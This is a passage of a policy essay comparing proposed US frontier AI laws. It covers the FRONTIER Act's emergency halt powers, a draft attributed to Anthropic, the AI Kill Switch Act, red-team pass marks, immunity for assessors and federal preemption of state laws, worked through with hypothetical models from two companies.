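- **The harms are uncertain.** A drug trial can measure side effects in patients. With AI, regulators may not know what harms to look for, let alone how likely they are.
- **The risks can spread.** Harm from a model can reach people who never used it, so a trial on users would miss much of it.
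- **Many parties are involved.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third put it in a product.

Approval at the point of sale would also come too late to prevent harm during development, such as the Hugging Face breach. A licence for training or internal use could cover that stage, but officials would then have to judge a model before there was much evidence about it.

Carpenter and Ezell object to a simple copy of drug regulation. They think experience with other AI rules and better tests could overcome some of the problems. That is a reason to collect comparable test results now, whichever design a legislature eventually prefers. The Congressional Research Service has raised with Congress the question of whether to require testing before release. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models. This process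 would amount to approval only if developers had to pass it before launching a model.

### One model under each design

In the earlier example, Larch and Hazel have identical models. Attacks on each model succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts, and each model is expected to lead to about 30 extra break-ins a year, at $1 million each. Larch's published limit is 2 successful attacks in 200, and Hazel's is 20 in 200. Suppose each company also estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a single attack causing $5 billion of damage, and expects its model to bring benefits worth $500 million a year.

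| Rule, applied on its own | Larch's model | Hazel's model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the process and the results | Released | Released |
| Obey your own published limit | Stopped | Released |
| Statutory pass mark of 2 in 200 (invented) | Stopped | Stopped |
| Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk (FRONTIER Act) | Meets the test | Meets the test |
| Court may halt a near-term risk above $1 billion (Anthropic's draft) | Probably released | Probably released |
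| Government approval | Delayed, then depends on the agency's limit | The same |

Under self-set limits, the more careful company loses its launch. A common pass mark stops both models.

Neither federal proposal would do much about the 30 ordinary break-ins. Together they cost $30 million a year, but each costs far less than $1 billion, so both calculations exclude them. Under the FRONTIER Act's test, the expected catastrophic loss is $5 million a year (0.001 × $5 billion), compared with $500 million of benefits.

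If the chance of the large attack were 1 in 20, the expected loss would rise to $250 million, and the model would still meet the benefit test. It would fail only if the chance were above 1 in 10. A judge applying Anthropic's trigger could reasonably halt the model well before that, since a 5% yearly chance of a $5 billion attack is hard to call unforeseeable. On these numbers, Anthropic's draft is stricter than the House bill's general test, though the bill also has a separate emergency power.

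### Who can halt a model

Three proposals would let the government halt a model, through quite different procedures. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the third in the table.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The Homeland Security Department |
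| What permits a halt | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, near-term risk above the stated size | A covered incident |
| Daily penalty for defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million | Not in Baker Botts' summary | Up to $20 million |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and can skip advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Until a final order replaces it, courts can hear only constitutional claims, so a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for weeks without a judge reviewing the evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.

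Anthropic's draft would have a judge rule before a model is made unavailable. That protects a developer better against a weak or hostile case, but a model that is helping attackers would remain available while the court worked to understand the evidence.

The bill's wording may give the Secretary more power than intended. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists now is imminent even if the disaster itself is not close. Almost any model with a material chance of causing a disaster would then pose an imminent risk. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying how likely the disaster must be and within what period.

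In other ways the bill is more exact than the export directive that Anthropic received over Fable 5. An order must describe the danger and state the criteria for lifting the order. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding behind a final order. A technical standard could be very useful here, because developers would know in advance how officials will measure the danger. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, but adding that duty would be a small change.

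The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which matters after something has gone wrong. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but it probably would not have covered that breach, because it applies to systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing.

### What following a standard should earn

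Lawmakers have several ways to reward developers for following a standard. The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, only requires developers to explain how they incorporate widely accepted practices. SB 813's rule on audits as evidence goes further, and the EU's presumption of conformity goes further still.

Stronger protection leads more companies to follow the standard, but it also makes the standard's omissions more harmful. If an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate created a presumption that a launch was safe, Hazel could claim that presumption for a model that Larch would withhold. A sensible rule would limit the protection to what the standard measures. If a developer followed a good standard for break-in tests, its figure of 12 in 200 could be presumed sound, but the developer would still have to show that the figure was acceptable.

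The FRONTIER Act gives its strongest protection to the assessors. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor that followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would take on work in which one missed danger could bankrupt them. But the immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, so the main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing a licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models that an assessor verified fell below the acceptable level, unless the assessor had caught the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That threat is a fairly strong incentive if the government can detect such failures.

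### Who updates which limit

Legislators would do better to settle political decisions in statute and leave numbers that may need changing every year to consensus standards. One workable division follows.

| Question | Who could settle it |
|---|---|
| Which harms must a developer prevent, and how much risk is too much? | The legislature |
| What pass mark follows for a named danger, such as help with break-ins? | A regulator, after public comment, with a yearly review |
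| How many attempts do testers need, how long does each last, and how do they score cheating? | NIST or a standards body |
| Does this model pass? | An assessor with access to the model |
| What happens if it fails? | The legislature |

The regulator has the hardest job because it must connect test scores to harm with little evidence. For some dangers, it may not yet be able to justify a numerical threshold. Until it can, it could require developers to set and defend their own.

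The FRONTIER Act requires assessors to show how their methods will keep pace with technology, and they can lose their licences if the methods become obsolete. But the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that decide which developers the bill covers. As training becomes more efficient, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency and to set thresholds that cover the developers who pose catastrophic risks, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

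### A floor or a ceiling for the states

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call **preemption**. States can demand more than Congress does if the federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said this would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the preemption clause to challenge other state measures in court (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

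The July bill would restrict states on fewer subjects, but it dropped the time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their powers over child safety, purchasing and general consumer protection. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

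Courts would have to resolve two problems in the text. First, developers' duty to publish frameworks begins a year after enactment, but the bill sets no later date for preemption, so states might lose the power to enforce their laws before the federal replacement starts. A state could reply that a law already in force is not "new". Second, it is unclear whether a state ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, like the one in SB 1047, would survive. It might, because a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, but another clause suggests that Congress meant to keep states out of decisions on release.

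On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make federal law a minimum standard for the states instead of a maximum. More protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on, and by the end of November there was no bill text.

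The industry's case for a ceiling is that companies need one set of rules. The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption that AI would be adopted faster. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only a few of them concern frontier developers. These figures are weak evidence for overriding frontier safety laws, especially as New York's law largely copies California's.

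States have also acted while Congress has not. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and the president will still be a Republican. At the December panel that Keith covered, neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

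Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises a difficulty with a federal floor, which is who decides whether a state law is "more protective." If federal law required an audit but no pass mark, and a state required a pass mark but no audit, neither would be plainly stricter. Congress could avoid most such disputes by requiring that laws be compared one duty at a time. It could also require every state to accept the same test, carried out to a national standard, while letting each state choose a stricter pass mark. Larch would then run its 200 attempts once, and a state that thought 2 successes too many could set the limit at zero.
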